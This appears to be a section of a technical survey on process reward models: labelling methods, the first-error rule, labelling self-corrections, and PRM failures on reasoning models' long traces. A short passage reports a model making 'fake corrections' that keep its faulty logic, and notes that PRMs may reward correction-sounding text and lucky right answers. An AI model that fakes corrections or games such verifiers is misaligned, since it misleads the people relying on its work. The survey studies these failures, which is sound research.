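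Hard and soft labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried every hard-label threshold from one to seven successes in eight, and performance fell as the threshold rose. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels more accurate than hard ones on a small test set of their own (70.1% against 63.3%), while Wang and colleagues saw no real difference. The best choice probably depends on how noisy the labels are and which kind of error is most common. The lenient one-success rule makes sense for the ordinary instruction-tuned completers that Zhang and colleagues used.

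The two methods can agree on a wrong label. If the completer repairs a subtle mistake and the judge misses it, both methods mark the step as correct and the filter keeps the solution. If the judge catches the mistake, the methods disagree and the filter drops the solution. The filter therefore tends to remove solutions with repairable mistakes, including many long traces.

### Exact labels from planners and proof checkers

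In some domains a program can grade every step exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or the Tower of Hanoi, written in a formal language called PDDL. Each puzzle has a starting state, a goal and rules for which actions are possible. A planner, which is a program that finds a shortest sequence of actions to the goal, lets them grade any action on five levels:

- **0:** the rules do not allow the action.
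- **0.25:** the goal can no longer be reached.
- **0.5:** the best plan now has to return to an earlier state.
- **0.75:** the action is valid but not on any shortest plan.
- **1:** the action is on a shortest plan.

At each state, their program grades several random actions, uses templates to turn them into English sentences, and then takes one optimal action to reach the next state. It produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 puzzles, using ordinary processors and no language model.

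To test whether learning to judge block-stacking helps a PRM judge mathematics, Pisano and Navigli added the planning data to existing training sets. On ProcessBench, which contains only mathematics, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data improved from 30.4 to 44.0, and one trained on PRM800K from 60.6 to 62.9. The released Qwen PRM went from 73.5 to 73.6 after further training on the planning data. Exact labels from another domain seem to help most when the mathematical labels are poor, though part of the gain may come from having more training data.

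Transfer was stronger outside mathematics. On questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, the Qwen PRM's average score rose from 28.2 to 31.8, and the average for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data rose from 4.6 to 18.4. Pisano and Navigli read 100 examples and found that the added data helped PRMs detect invalid assumptions, badly set-up problems and calculation errors. They suggest that learning to check whether an action's preconditions hold carries over to ordinary reasoning.

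These traces still differ greatly from those of a reasoning model. The shortest plans average about eight actions, and Pisano and Navigli left out very long ones because they are hard for PRMs to learn from. The program also always continues with an optimal action, so every graded step follows a prefix with no mistakes. The PRM learns that an action which will have to be undone is poor, but its training traces contain no examples of backtracking.

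Logic and formal proof offer exact labels too. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduced FOVER, which checks each step of a formal solution with the automatic logic solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle. Rahman and Alsharari (2026) report in *VeriBound* that PRMs trained on these labels also got better at checking ordinary mathematics and general reasoning, though no theory explained why.

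Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which a solver can't process. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applied solver checks to logical reasoning written in English, and its gains held when three other tools replaced the Z3 solver. One of them, Isabelle, found a proof or a counterexample for all but two of 6,880 distinct queries. The verdicts on formal statements are therefore very reliable. But if a formula misstates the English sentence, every solver will check the same wrong formula, so their agreement can't reveal the mistake.

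### The standard loss and the first-error rule

Whatever the source of the labels, a discriminative PRM, which outputs a score directly, usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one trace, with labels $y_t$ and scores $r_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \Big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t) \Big].$$

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the step is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The general form in the survey by Zheng and colleagues includes every step in the loss. Many PRMs instead stop at the first wrong step by setting $m$ to its position, or to the last step if there is no error.

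This cut-off determines what the PRM learns. In the six-step trace, a careful annotator would label steps 1 to 3 as 1, 1 and 0, and then stop. Steps 4 to 6 add nothing to the loss, so the PRM learns nothing from the line that notices the double count. Across the whole dataset, every labelled step follows a prefix without errors. In the notation of the previous section, where $c_t = 1$ means that the first $t$ steps contain no error, the PRM learns to estimate

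$$r_t \approx \Pr(c_t = 1 \mid c_{t-1} = 1,\, h_t).$$

The product of these scores then estimates the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions this way. The PRM still scores steps 4, 5 and 6, but it was never trained on steps that follow a mistake. If step 3 gets 0.1, the product is at most 0.1, however good the later correction is. In effect, every step after the first mistake counts as wrong, a convention called the *first-error rule*.

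Math-Shepherd doesn't impose the rule, because it labels every step from fresh continuations, so a step that repairs an error can get a 1. Other later work did adopt the rule. Luo and colleagues cited Lightman and colleagues for the view that labels up to the first error are enough, and built their search around it. Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first error because they considered the validity of those steps irrelevant, and they also instructed their judge to stop at the first error.

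Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake for more practical reasons. It kept annotation cheap and made the comparison with ORMs more straightforward, since both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. They expected that labelling later steps too would give the PRM an even greater advantage.

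## Labelling traces that make mistakes and correct them

Researchers who label the steps after a mistake have to decide what "correct" means for those steps, and many still avoid deciding. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a logical expression. The policy drops a pair of parentheses in its second step, which changes the order of operations. Some of its later steps are valid for the altered expression, but they no longer answer the original problem. The study's dataset therefore ends each trace at its first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps the first-error convention for much the same reason.

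Labelling only the first error loses little if the policy never goes back, but long traces contain a great deal of reasoning after that error. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used language models to find the errors in traces from Qwen3-8B and link each error to the earlier one that caused it. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the first solution in a trace contained about seven independent errors on average, and each of these led to about six more. That suggests nearly 50 errors per solution, and a first-error label marks only one of them.

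### How existing PRMs treat a repaired mistake

*Beyond the First Error*, by Yang and colleagues, introduced rules for labelling traces in which the policy corrects its own mistakes. The paper first tested three open PRMs on two sets of solutions, all of which reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, while the other contained mistakes that the policy later corrected. The PRMs had to judge whether each solution was correct. Accuracy fell from 0.98 on the first set to 0.88 on the second for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 0.93 to 0.59 for Skywork-PRM-7B, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

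Correct step scoring may explain part of this drop. A solution with a repaired mistake contains a wrong step, and a PRM is trained to give such steps low scores. Whether the whole solution then counts as incorrect depends on how the step scores are combined. The solutions with repairs may also have been longer or come from harder problems. Still, a verifier that rejects almost three quarters of such solutions, as the Math-Shepherd PRM did, is of little use for choosing among a reasoning model's answers.

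### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues first redrew the step boundaries. They took about 2,000 long traces from public datasets, removed the line breaks, and had a language model divide the text into new steps, each a distinct unit of reasoning. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on the result to write long traces and mark its own steps. Its solutions averaged 13 steps on MATH problems and 26 on AIME problems, with roughly 400 to 500 tokens per step. These solutions have few enough steps for a judge model to read and label every one.

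A step that contains an error of its own gets a 0. Two rules cover steps that follow an earlier mistake:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on the mistake, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is also wrong.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is correct.

The judge also sees the right answer, and a further instruction tells it to label the last step by whether the trace's final answer matches. For the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the two conventions give these labels:

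| Step | First-error rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3 sum to 1683 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Multiples of 5 sum to 1050 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The total is 2733 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The answer looks like 2733 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Multiples of 15 were counted twice | 0 | 1 |
| 6. 2733 − 315 = 2418 | 0 | 1 |

Labels can now rise from 0 to 1, so the product of the step scores no longer estimates the chance that a solution is sound. Yang and colleagues instead rank solutions by the last step's score.

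Under these rules, a step gets no credit for containing a word such as "wait". In one labelled example from the paper, the policy has to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed. In step 5 it divides a runner's time by her distance instead of the reverse, and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. In step 6 it ranks the runners using the wrong figure. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait" and check the work, but step 7 reuses the wrong figure, and step 8 repeats the inverted division and states that it is correct. Step 9 is the first to state that 4 divided by 2.5 cannot be less than 1. OpenAI's o1, used as the judge, labelled steps 5 to 8 as wrong and the other seven steps as correct.

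Some cases remain unclear. Suppose the policy had written, between steps 4 and 5 of the six-step trace, that there are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100. This is true and does not depend on the double count, but it repairs nothing. It would get a 0 under the judge's instructions because it offers no correction or new idea. It would count as correct under the labelling guide for *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings. Under that guide, a later step inherits an error only if it uses the error as a "load-bearing premise". Traces with several uncorrected errors are even harder to label, since a step can repair one error while relying on another.

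A model may also claim to correct a mistake without fixing it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to tell the model that it had made an error. During the first solution, it corrected the error 67.1% of the time and made a fake correction 32.4% of the time, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and outright refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% for true corrections. A PRM that scores each step as it appears can't check whether the policy followed through on a correction, as a judge that reads the whole trace can, so it may learn to reward sentences that only sound like corrections.

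One alternative is to record more than correctness. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), graduate annotators assessed the correctness and usefulness of each section of a long trace separately, and noted changes of strategy and whether any reflection was efficient. Such labels could distinguish a correct but useless check from a correction that fixes the solution, though they take far more human work than a single 0 or 1.

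### How well the new labels work

Yang and colleagues used the judge to collect 1.7 million training samples from solutions to MATH training problems and AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on these samples and tested it on 800 solutions with labelled steps. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted steps that are correct) and recall (the share of correct steps that are accepted). The new PRM scored 0.828, and the best of five others, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 0.768.

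The test favours the new PRM because its own generator wrote the solutions, and o1 and human annotators labelled them using the same rules as in training. The other PRMs also don't fail in the way the first-error rule would suggest. A PRM that learned to reject everything after a mistake should have low recall, but Qwen's PRM accepted 97.2% of the correct steps. Its weakness was its precision of 63.4%, because it also accepted many wrong steps.

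Two PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd labels had opposite faults. The one Yang and colleagues trained accepted 99.4% of correct steps, while the released version accepted only 37.6%, so the labelling convention can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues' PRM had a precision of 61.3%, which means at most about 62% of the test steps were correct. A verifier that accepted every step could score as high as 0.76, so Qwen's 0.768 may reflect little skill at finding errors.

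The new PRM's clearest gain in choosing answers was on 500 MATH problems. Given 64 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it reached 26.7%, the same as the released Math-Shepherd PRM. In a search that kept the best of eight candidates for each step, it led by one percentage point on MATH and by one problem on AIME.

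The advantage over the average of the other PRMs was larger on problems that required more reasoning. It was 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.0 on MATH, 7.1 on the competition problems of OlympiadBench and 8.0 on AIME. The number of words signalling reflection rose in the same order, from 2.5 to 12 per solution, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the method suits reflective reasoning. But the problems also became harder in that order, and GSM8K scores were already around 95%, which left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM, which again beat versions trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data. Its reported 96.4% on MATH is so far above every other MATH result in the paper that it may be a misprint.

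A better test used traces from another policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. For each AIME problem, Yang and colleagues kept ten solutions, at most two of them correct, so a random choice would succeed at most 20% of the time. The new PRM chose a correct solution for 16 of the 30 problems with steps divided at words that signal reflection, and for 15 with steps divided at blank lines. Qwen's PRM, the best of the others, chose correctly for 11 and 10. This is good evidence that the new PRM can judge long traces from outside its training data, although with only 30 problems the margin is uncertain.

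None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the new rules, because the other PRMs were trained on much shorter solutions. An experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer. They trained one PRM on all the labels, a second on the same solutions cut off at the first error, and a third on those cut-off solutions plus enough extra ones to match the first PRM's number of labels. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each PRM chose a correct answer from N solutions.

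| Training data | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 16 | MATH, N = 32 | MATH, N = 64 | AIME, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 78.6 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 23.3 |
| Up to the first error | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| Up to the first error, more solutions | 77.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 16.7 |

Labels beyond the first error helped a little when the number of solutions was fixed. When the number of labels was fixed, they made no consistent difference on MATH and gave a lead of just two problems on AIME. The new PRM's advantage over older ones therefore probably comes mostly from its training on long traces with a capable judge, and less from the labels on later steps.

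This experiment may also understate the value of those labels. It tested only the choice among finished answers, which depends on the last step's score. Since the judge labels the last step by the final answer, that score resembles the output of an ORM. Labels on repairs should matter more for finding errors or guiding a search, which the experiment didn't test.

Repairs may also be too rare to affect the results much. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point in a trace where the policy reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the time the policy confirmed its previous answer, and the rate at which it replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy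 by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These counts understate how often repairs occur, because they leave out mistakes that a policy corrects before it reaches any answer, such as an algebra slip fixed two lines later.

### Dependence on the labelling model

Yang and colleagues also measured how much rollout labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the same segmented traces, then used each to label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions by Math-Shepherd's method. The models' labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement declined as solutions got longer. Because both models labelled the same text, the soundness of the reasoning can't explain the difference. The Llama model was much weaker at mathematics, and probably failed more often to reach the correct answer from sound prefixes, especially on the harder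 problems that produce long solutions.

Rollout labels also took a lot of compute. Generating eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or 120 days on eight GPUs. Yang and colleagues describe the judge as much faster.

They then trained one PRM on these rollout labels and another on the judge's labels for the same solutions. When the PRMs chose among 64 MATH solutions written by the Qwen model, the judge's labels raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.6%. For solutions written by the Llama model, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 51.8%. The paper emphasises that the gap between the two generators shrank from 32.4 to 26.8 percentage points, and takes this as a sign of a more robust PRM. Most of the gap exists because the Llama model is weaker, which no verifier can change. The judge's labels raised accuracy over three times as much for the Llama solutions,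 which is more informative. Rollout labels may have been fitted to the Qwen model's particular strengths, because it wrote both the training solutions and the continuations. However, the Llama model also had more room to improve.

Label quality also depends on the model used as the judge. When human annotators checked each verdict and its explanation, they approved 96.3% of o1's labels, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The latter two were capable general models of their time, so applying the rules evidently required strong reasoning. The annotators saw the judge's answers before deciding, which may have made them more willing to agree.

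### Removing successes that depend on a later correction

Rollout labels can still be used if misleading continuations don't count as successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a two-stage method for this. In the first stage, a judge reads each continuation that reached the right answer and decides whether it did so by correcting the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. The usual one-success rule then applies to the eight continuations.

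In the six-step trace, this would remove much of the difference between the weak and the strong corrector. Any continuation from the end of step 3 has to undo the double count to reach 2418, so none of the successes count and step 3 gets a 0 whichever policy writes the continuations. Step 5 keeps its 1 because later steps build on it without revising it. Step 4's label is less certain, because the judge's instructions cover flaws that began in the current step or were caused by it, while step 4 only repeats an error from step 3. The method has no explicit rule for error propagation.

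The second stage deals with sound steps that were marked wrong because the completer failed. A PRM trained on the corrected labels scores all the steps again. If its score $r_t$ differs from the label $y_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta,\\ y_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A step labelled 0 that scores 0.9 would get a new label of 0.9. The PRM is then retrained, and the process repeats with $\delta$ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This relies on the PRM being right more often than the labels it disagrees with. Where it is confidently wrong, the procedure reinforces the mistake.

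The first stage made the labels more accurate, raising their F1 score against human labels from PRM800K from 0.521 to 0.685 when a general 7-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations. PRMs trained on the same 128,000 solutions scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with ordinary rollout labels, 44.3 with corrected labels and 57.4 after the second stage. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored much higher, at 73.5, but it was trained on over ten times as much data. The final PRM reached 75.9% when choosing among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, about the same as a majority vote at 75.8%.

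These results are for short solutions. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models wrote the training data, and ProcessBench tests only whether a verifier can find the first error. The method makes labels more accurate when the completer can correct itself, but nobody has shown that the resulting PRM can recognise a correction inside a long trace.

### Early repairs and late bursts

Even if every label is accurate, a correct repair doesn't always mean that a trace is going well. Rezazadeh and Davoodi studied backtracking in Qwen3-8B's AIME traces. They had the same model, with long reasoning switched off, rate how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work. They counted lines rated above a severity threshold as backtracks, and grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts.

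At moderate thresholds, over 90% of correct traces contained a backtrack, so the presence of one is weak evidence that a trace is wrong. On the 2024 AIME, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. The difference was larger in the last twentieth of a trace, where backtracks made up 4–5% of lines in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained about 4.7 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with about 1.8 in correct ones. Wrong traces had more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and dataset too, which included science questions as well as mathematics.

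Under error cessation, the first successful repair and the fifteenth both get a label of 1. These labels are correct for each step, but they don't train a PRM to recognize that repeated late reversals often precede a wrong answer, even though the earlier reversals are all in its input prefix. A verifier meant to predict success would need another training signal for that pattern.

It is also unclear how much the pattern adds to simpler signals such as length. On the 2024 AIME, only 55% of the lines rated 60 to 70 out of 100 for severity came from wrong traces, so a single serious backtrack is weak evidence of failure. Discarding every trace over 10,000 words raised the accuracy of the remaining 2024 traces from 73.2% to 82.9%. A filter based on bursts discarded more traces but raised accuracy only to 77.8%.

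## Testing whether a verifier works on another model's long traces

People usually apply a PRM to a policy that its developers never sampled from. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on solutions from ordinary models, and other researchers have since used it to guide reasoning models. *Fixed-policy training* means fitting a PRM to traces from one or a few unchanging policies and then using it on others. A PRM trained this way can fail on those other policies even if its training labels are accurate.

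### Unfamiliar prefixes and changed labels

Write $\pi_0$ for the policy whose traces trained the PRM and $\pi_1$ for the policy whose traces it now scores. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the distribution of prefixes that a policy $\pi$ produces, $y^{\pi}(h)$ the right label for a prefix $h$, and $R(h)$ the PRM's score for the last step in $h$. Training makes the average loss $\ell$ small on the old policy's prefixes and labels:

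$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\pi_0}}\big[\ell\big(R(h),\, y^{\pi_0}(h)\big)\big].$$

The user needs it to be small on the new policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\pi_1}}\big[\ell\big(R(h),\, y^{\pi_1}(h)\big)\big].$$

The prefixes differ, so the PRM may have to score text unlike anything it learned from. The labels stay the same if the score stands for correctness, but they change with the policy if it stands for value. For a PRM that predicts value, the error splits into two parts:

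$$R(h) - V^{\pi_1}(h) = \big[R(h) - V^{\pi_0}(h)\big] + \big[V^{\pi_0}(h) - V^{\pi_1}(h)\big].$$

The first bracket is the PRM's error on the quantity it was trained to predict, which tends to grow on unfamiliar prefixes. The second is the difference between the two policies' values, which remains even if the PRM fits its training target perfectly. After step 4 of the six-step trace, the weak corrector's value was 0.125 and the strong corrector's was 0.875, so a perfect PRM for the weak corrector would be 0.75 too low for the strong one. More varied training text would not remove that error. The PRM would need labels from the new policy or information about which policy it is scoring. Hard rollout labels also depend on the policy, although developers often treat them as correctness labels.

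### Why length makes prefixes less familiar

A policy writes each step after reading all the earlier ones, so small differences between policies accumulate. The probability of a trace of $T$ steps is a product, and so is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies:

$$\frac{p^{\pi_1}(h_T)}{p^{\pi_0}(h_T)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_1(s_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_0(s_t \mid h_{t-1})}.$$

Suppose each step is typically half as likely under the old policy as under the new one. A seven-step solution is then 128 times less likely under the old policy, and a 150-step trace about $10^{45}$ times less likely.

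These ratios exaggerate the practical problem, because a good verifier can ignore most differences in wording. It matters more whether the prefix contains a kind of behaviour missing from the training data, such as a retraction. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing one, about 13% of seven-step traces will contain at least one, compared with 95% of 150-step traces. The retraction then stays in the PRM's input for every later step, even when those steps are ordinary algebra. A long trace may also exceed the PRM's context window.

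### Guiding reasoning models with a PRM for short solutions

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on seven policies, three of them reasoning models. At each blank line, the policy generated five candidate next steps, and the procedure kept the one with the highest PRM score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one ordinary attempt, followed by the percentage solved with PRM guidance.

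| Policy | Reasoning model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | No | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | No | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | No | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Yes | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
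| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance raised accuracy for the ordinary models in all twelve comparisons and lowered it for the reasoning models in eight of nine. Choosing among the five candidates at random would give the same accuracy as ordinary sampling, so the drops suggest that the PRM tended to prefer worse steps. Most of the drops are small, though. Qwen3-8B's on MATH-500 was about six problems out of 500.

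DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it has no separate thinking phase, and it benefited from guidance. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the thinking style, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the problem.

The paper concludes that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench with PRM guidance, the largest percentage-point gain in the table. Without guidance, the same model scored 54% on MATH-500, far below the 89.1% DeepSeek reported when it released the model. A limit on output length could explain such a gap. If the experiment cut many traces short, the results partly measure whether guidance made traces shorter, not only whether it chose better steps.

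Some of the reasoning models also had little room to improve. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four attempts, so even a perfect choice among four answers would have added only one point. This can't explain why accuracy fell, because DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had more room to improve and guidance still lowered its accuracy from 54% to 49.4%. It solved 65% of the same problems in at least one of four attempts.

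The guidance method may also be poorly suited to long traces. The PRM chooses between short fragments at every blank line, which can mean over 150 choices in one trace. If it scores confident-sounding fragments slightly higher, the effect over that many choices could be to steer the policy away from checking its work. The same PRM might do better at choosing between finished answers, which this experiment did not test.

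### Formatting features inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the PRM. They first fitted linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a network's internal activations to predict a quantity, in this case the PRM's own final score. They used 12,000 steps from each policy. For ordinary solutions, probes on the early layers explained almost none of the variation in scores, and probes on the later half of the network did best. For reasoning traces, the probes explained over 60% of the variation from the second of 28 layers onward.

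Early layers have done little processing of the text, so a score that can be predicted from them probably depends on simple properties of the step. The PRM may be scoring reasoning traces by their style, or the traces may contain many similar fragments, such as "Let me check that", which a PRM might reasonably score alike.

To find out which properties were involved, they trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and researchers interpret each feature by reading the text that activates it. The set contained 32,768 features, of which 60 were active at a time. For each feature in layer 15, they compared its mean activation per token on reasoning traces, $\bar{a}_{\text{r}}$, with that on ordinary solutions, $\bar{a}_{\text{o}}$:

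$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{r}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{r}} + \bar{a}_{\text{o}}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally active on both. Fifty features consistently scored above 0.7 and passed a statistical test on held-out comparisons. Ten of them responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder" and "perimeter". The other 40, or 80%, responded to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting details.

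The 80% applies to only 50 of 32,768 features, which Dontsov and colleagues selected because they were more active on reasoning traces. Reasoning traces are formatted differently, so a search for features that distinguish them was likely to find formatting. The analysis also doesn't show that these features affect the PRM's scores. A direct test would switch the features off and measure how much the scores change. The finding does show that the PRM detects the unfamiliar formatting, which makes formatting a plausible cause of its errors.

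### Finding errors in long traces

Guided search tests a PRM indirectly, through the answers its scores lead to. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* instead compares PRM scores with human labels. Its dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Just under half are on mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

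The researchers split each trace at blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per trace. Automatic checks picked out traces that probably had wrong answers, and graduate annotators marked the sections that contained errors. The annotators also found that about two thirds of the reflections in the traces were useless, so a PRM that rewarded every reflection would be wrong about most of them.

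A PRM returns a number, so the test needs a threshold below which a section counts as wrong. The researchers doubted that a threshold from short solutions would carry over, and calculated a new one for each PRM from its scores on DeltaBench:

$$t = \mu - \sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They computed F1 for the erroneous sections of each trace and then averaged over traces. They also tested *critics*, which are general language models prompted to read the whole trace and list the sections with errors.

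The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2, and its 72-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower at 26.4. Four other PRMs scored between 2.2 and 12.0. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 40.8, but R1 (28.4) and o1-preview (27.0) did worse as critics than the small Qwen PRM. Much stronger models have since replaced these early-2025 ones, so 40.8 is little evidence of what a good critic can do now.

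The choice of threshold matters more than the gap between PRMs and critics. In a second analysis, the researchers set the threshold at the 5th percentile of all the PRM's scores. The F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B then rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above the best critic's. They consider this an overestimate because the threshold marks a fixed share of scores as errors in a dataset chosen for its errors. But the original rule also takes its threshold from the test data, and it works badly for some PRMs. For example, if the scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.38, the threshold is 0.02, and almost no section counts as wrong.

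Something like this probably happened to the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which found only 2.5% of the erroneous sections and came last with an F1 of 2.2. On a measure that doesn't use a threshold, it did better than some of the others. The section it scored lowest contained an error in 31.6% of traces. For the two Llama-based PRMs, which had much higher F1 scores of 9.5 and 12.0, this was true in only 9.0% and 12.6% of traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B led on this measure too, at 49.2%.

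DeltaBench also provides some evidence against the argument about length. The critics' scores fell markedly between traces of 1,000–3,000 tokens and those of 4,000–7,000, while the PRMs' scores stayed fairly steady. The researchers attribute this to PRMs judging a trace section by section. However, the PRMs were weak at every length, so their scores had less room to fall. The unfamiliar style of reasoning traces may already cause most of their loss in performance within the first thousand tokens.

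A critic's results can also vary with its prompt. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) adapted DeltaBench's prompt to single sentences and used it with the newer GPT-5 on a separate dataset. GPT-5 found 4.1% of the errors with this prompt and 65.8% with a differently worded one. A critic's low score may therefore reflect its instructions more than its ability.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A PRM can also look accurate because it has learned to predict the final answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, using solutions to mathematics and coding problems written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded whether each answer was right and, separately, how much of the reasoning was valid, using human raters supported by arithmetic checkers and code execution. They then scored the solutions with two PRMs, one of them trained on the human labels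 in PRM800K.

Both PRMs' scores correlated much more strongly with the correctness of the final answer than with the validity of the reasoning. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning scored about as well as sound ones, and solutions with mostly valid reasoning but a wrong answer scored about as badly as those with nothing right in them.

The result for lucky guesses is more worrying than the one for near misses. A PRM that correctly finds the mistake in a near miss may give the whole solution a low score, depending on how the step scores are combined. But the PRMs evidently missed the mistakes in lucky guesses or gave them little weight. Human step labels did not prevent this, so outcome-based labels can't be the only cause.

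These were short solutions by an ordinary model. The problem could be worse in long traces, because a repaired trace and a lucky guess both contain a mistake and end with the right answer. A PRM that mainly predicts the answer would accept both, so on a test made up only of repaired traces it would appear to recognise the repairs.

### Results depend on the pair of models

PRMs can work on another policy's traces. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained PRMs on solutions by a fairly weak Mistral model and used them to choose among answers from two stronger models. The chosen answers were still better than a single attempt by the same stronger model, although the gains were smaller than on Mistral's own solutions. All three models wrote ordinary solutions, so the stronger models' solutions were similar in style to the PRMs' training data, though the mathematics was better.

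PRMs seem to have more trouble with a change in the policy's style than with a change in its ability. In Dontsov and colleagues' experiment, the same PRM helped four ordinary policies of very different strength but mostly failed on three reasoning models. The ReasonFlux-PRM study also found in its initial tests that existing PRMs judged thinking trajectories poorly.

The best way to use a PRM also depends on the policy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared methods for using extra compute on each problem, across several policies and PRMs, and found that no method was best throughout. Step-by-step search tended to suit small policies, while larger ones did better when they wrote complete answers and the PRM chose between them. Search guided by a PRM trained on longer solutions also produced longer solutions, apparently because training had biased the PRM toward the style of the policy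 that wrote its training data. A PRM's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with a policy that the benchmark does not include.

### What the common benchmarks contain

Developers most often report results on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions by ordinary open models to school, competition and olympiad problems. The verifier must find the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none. Because the task ends at the first error, ProcessBench doesn't test whether a verifier recognises when a solution later corrects that error.

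PRMBench tests for particular kinds of fault, using correct solutions that a language model has altered, for example by adding a redundant step, a circular argument or a contradiction. Its results can show that a PRM is good at spotting false statements but poor at noticing missing conditions. But the altered solutions are short, and their errors are artificial, so they contain no examples of a policy making a mistake and then trying to recover from it.

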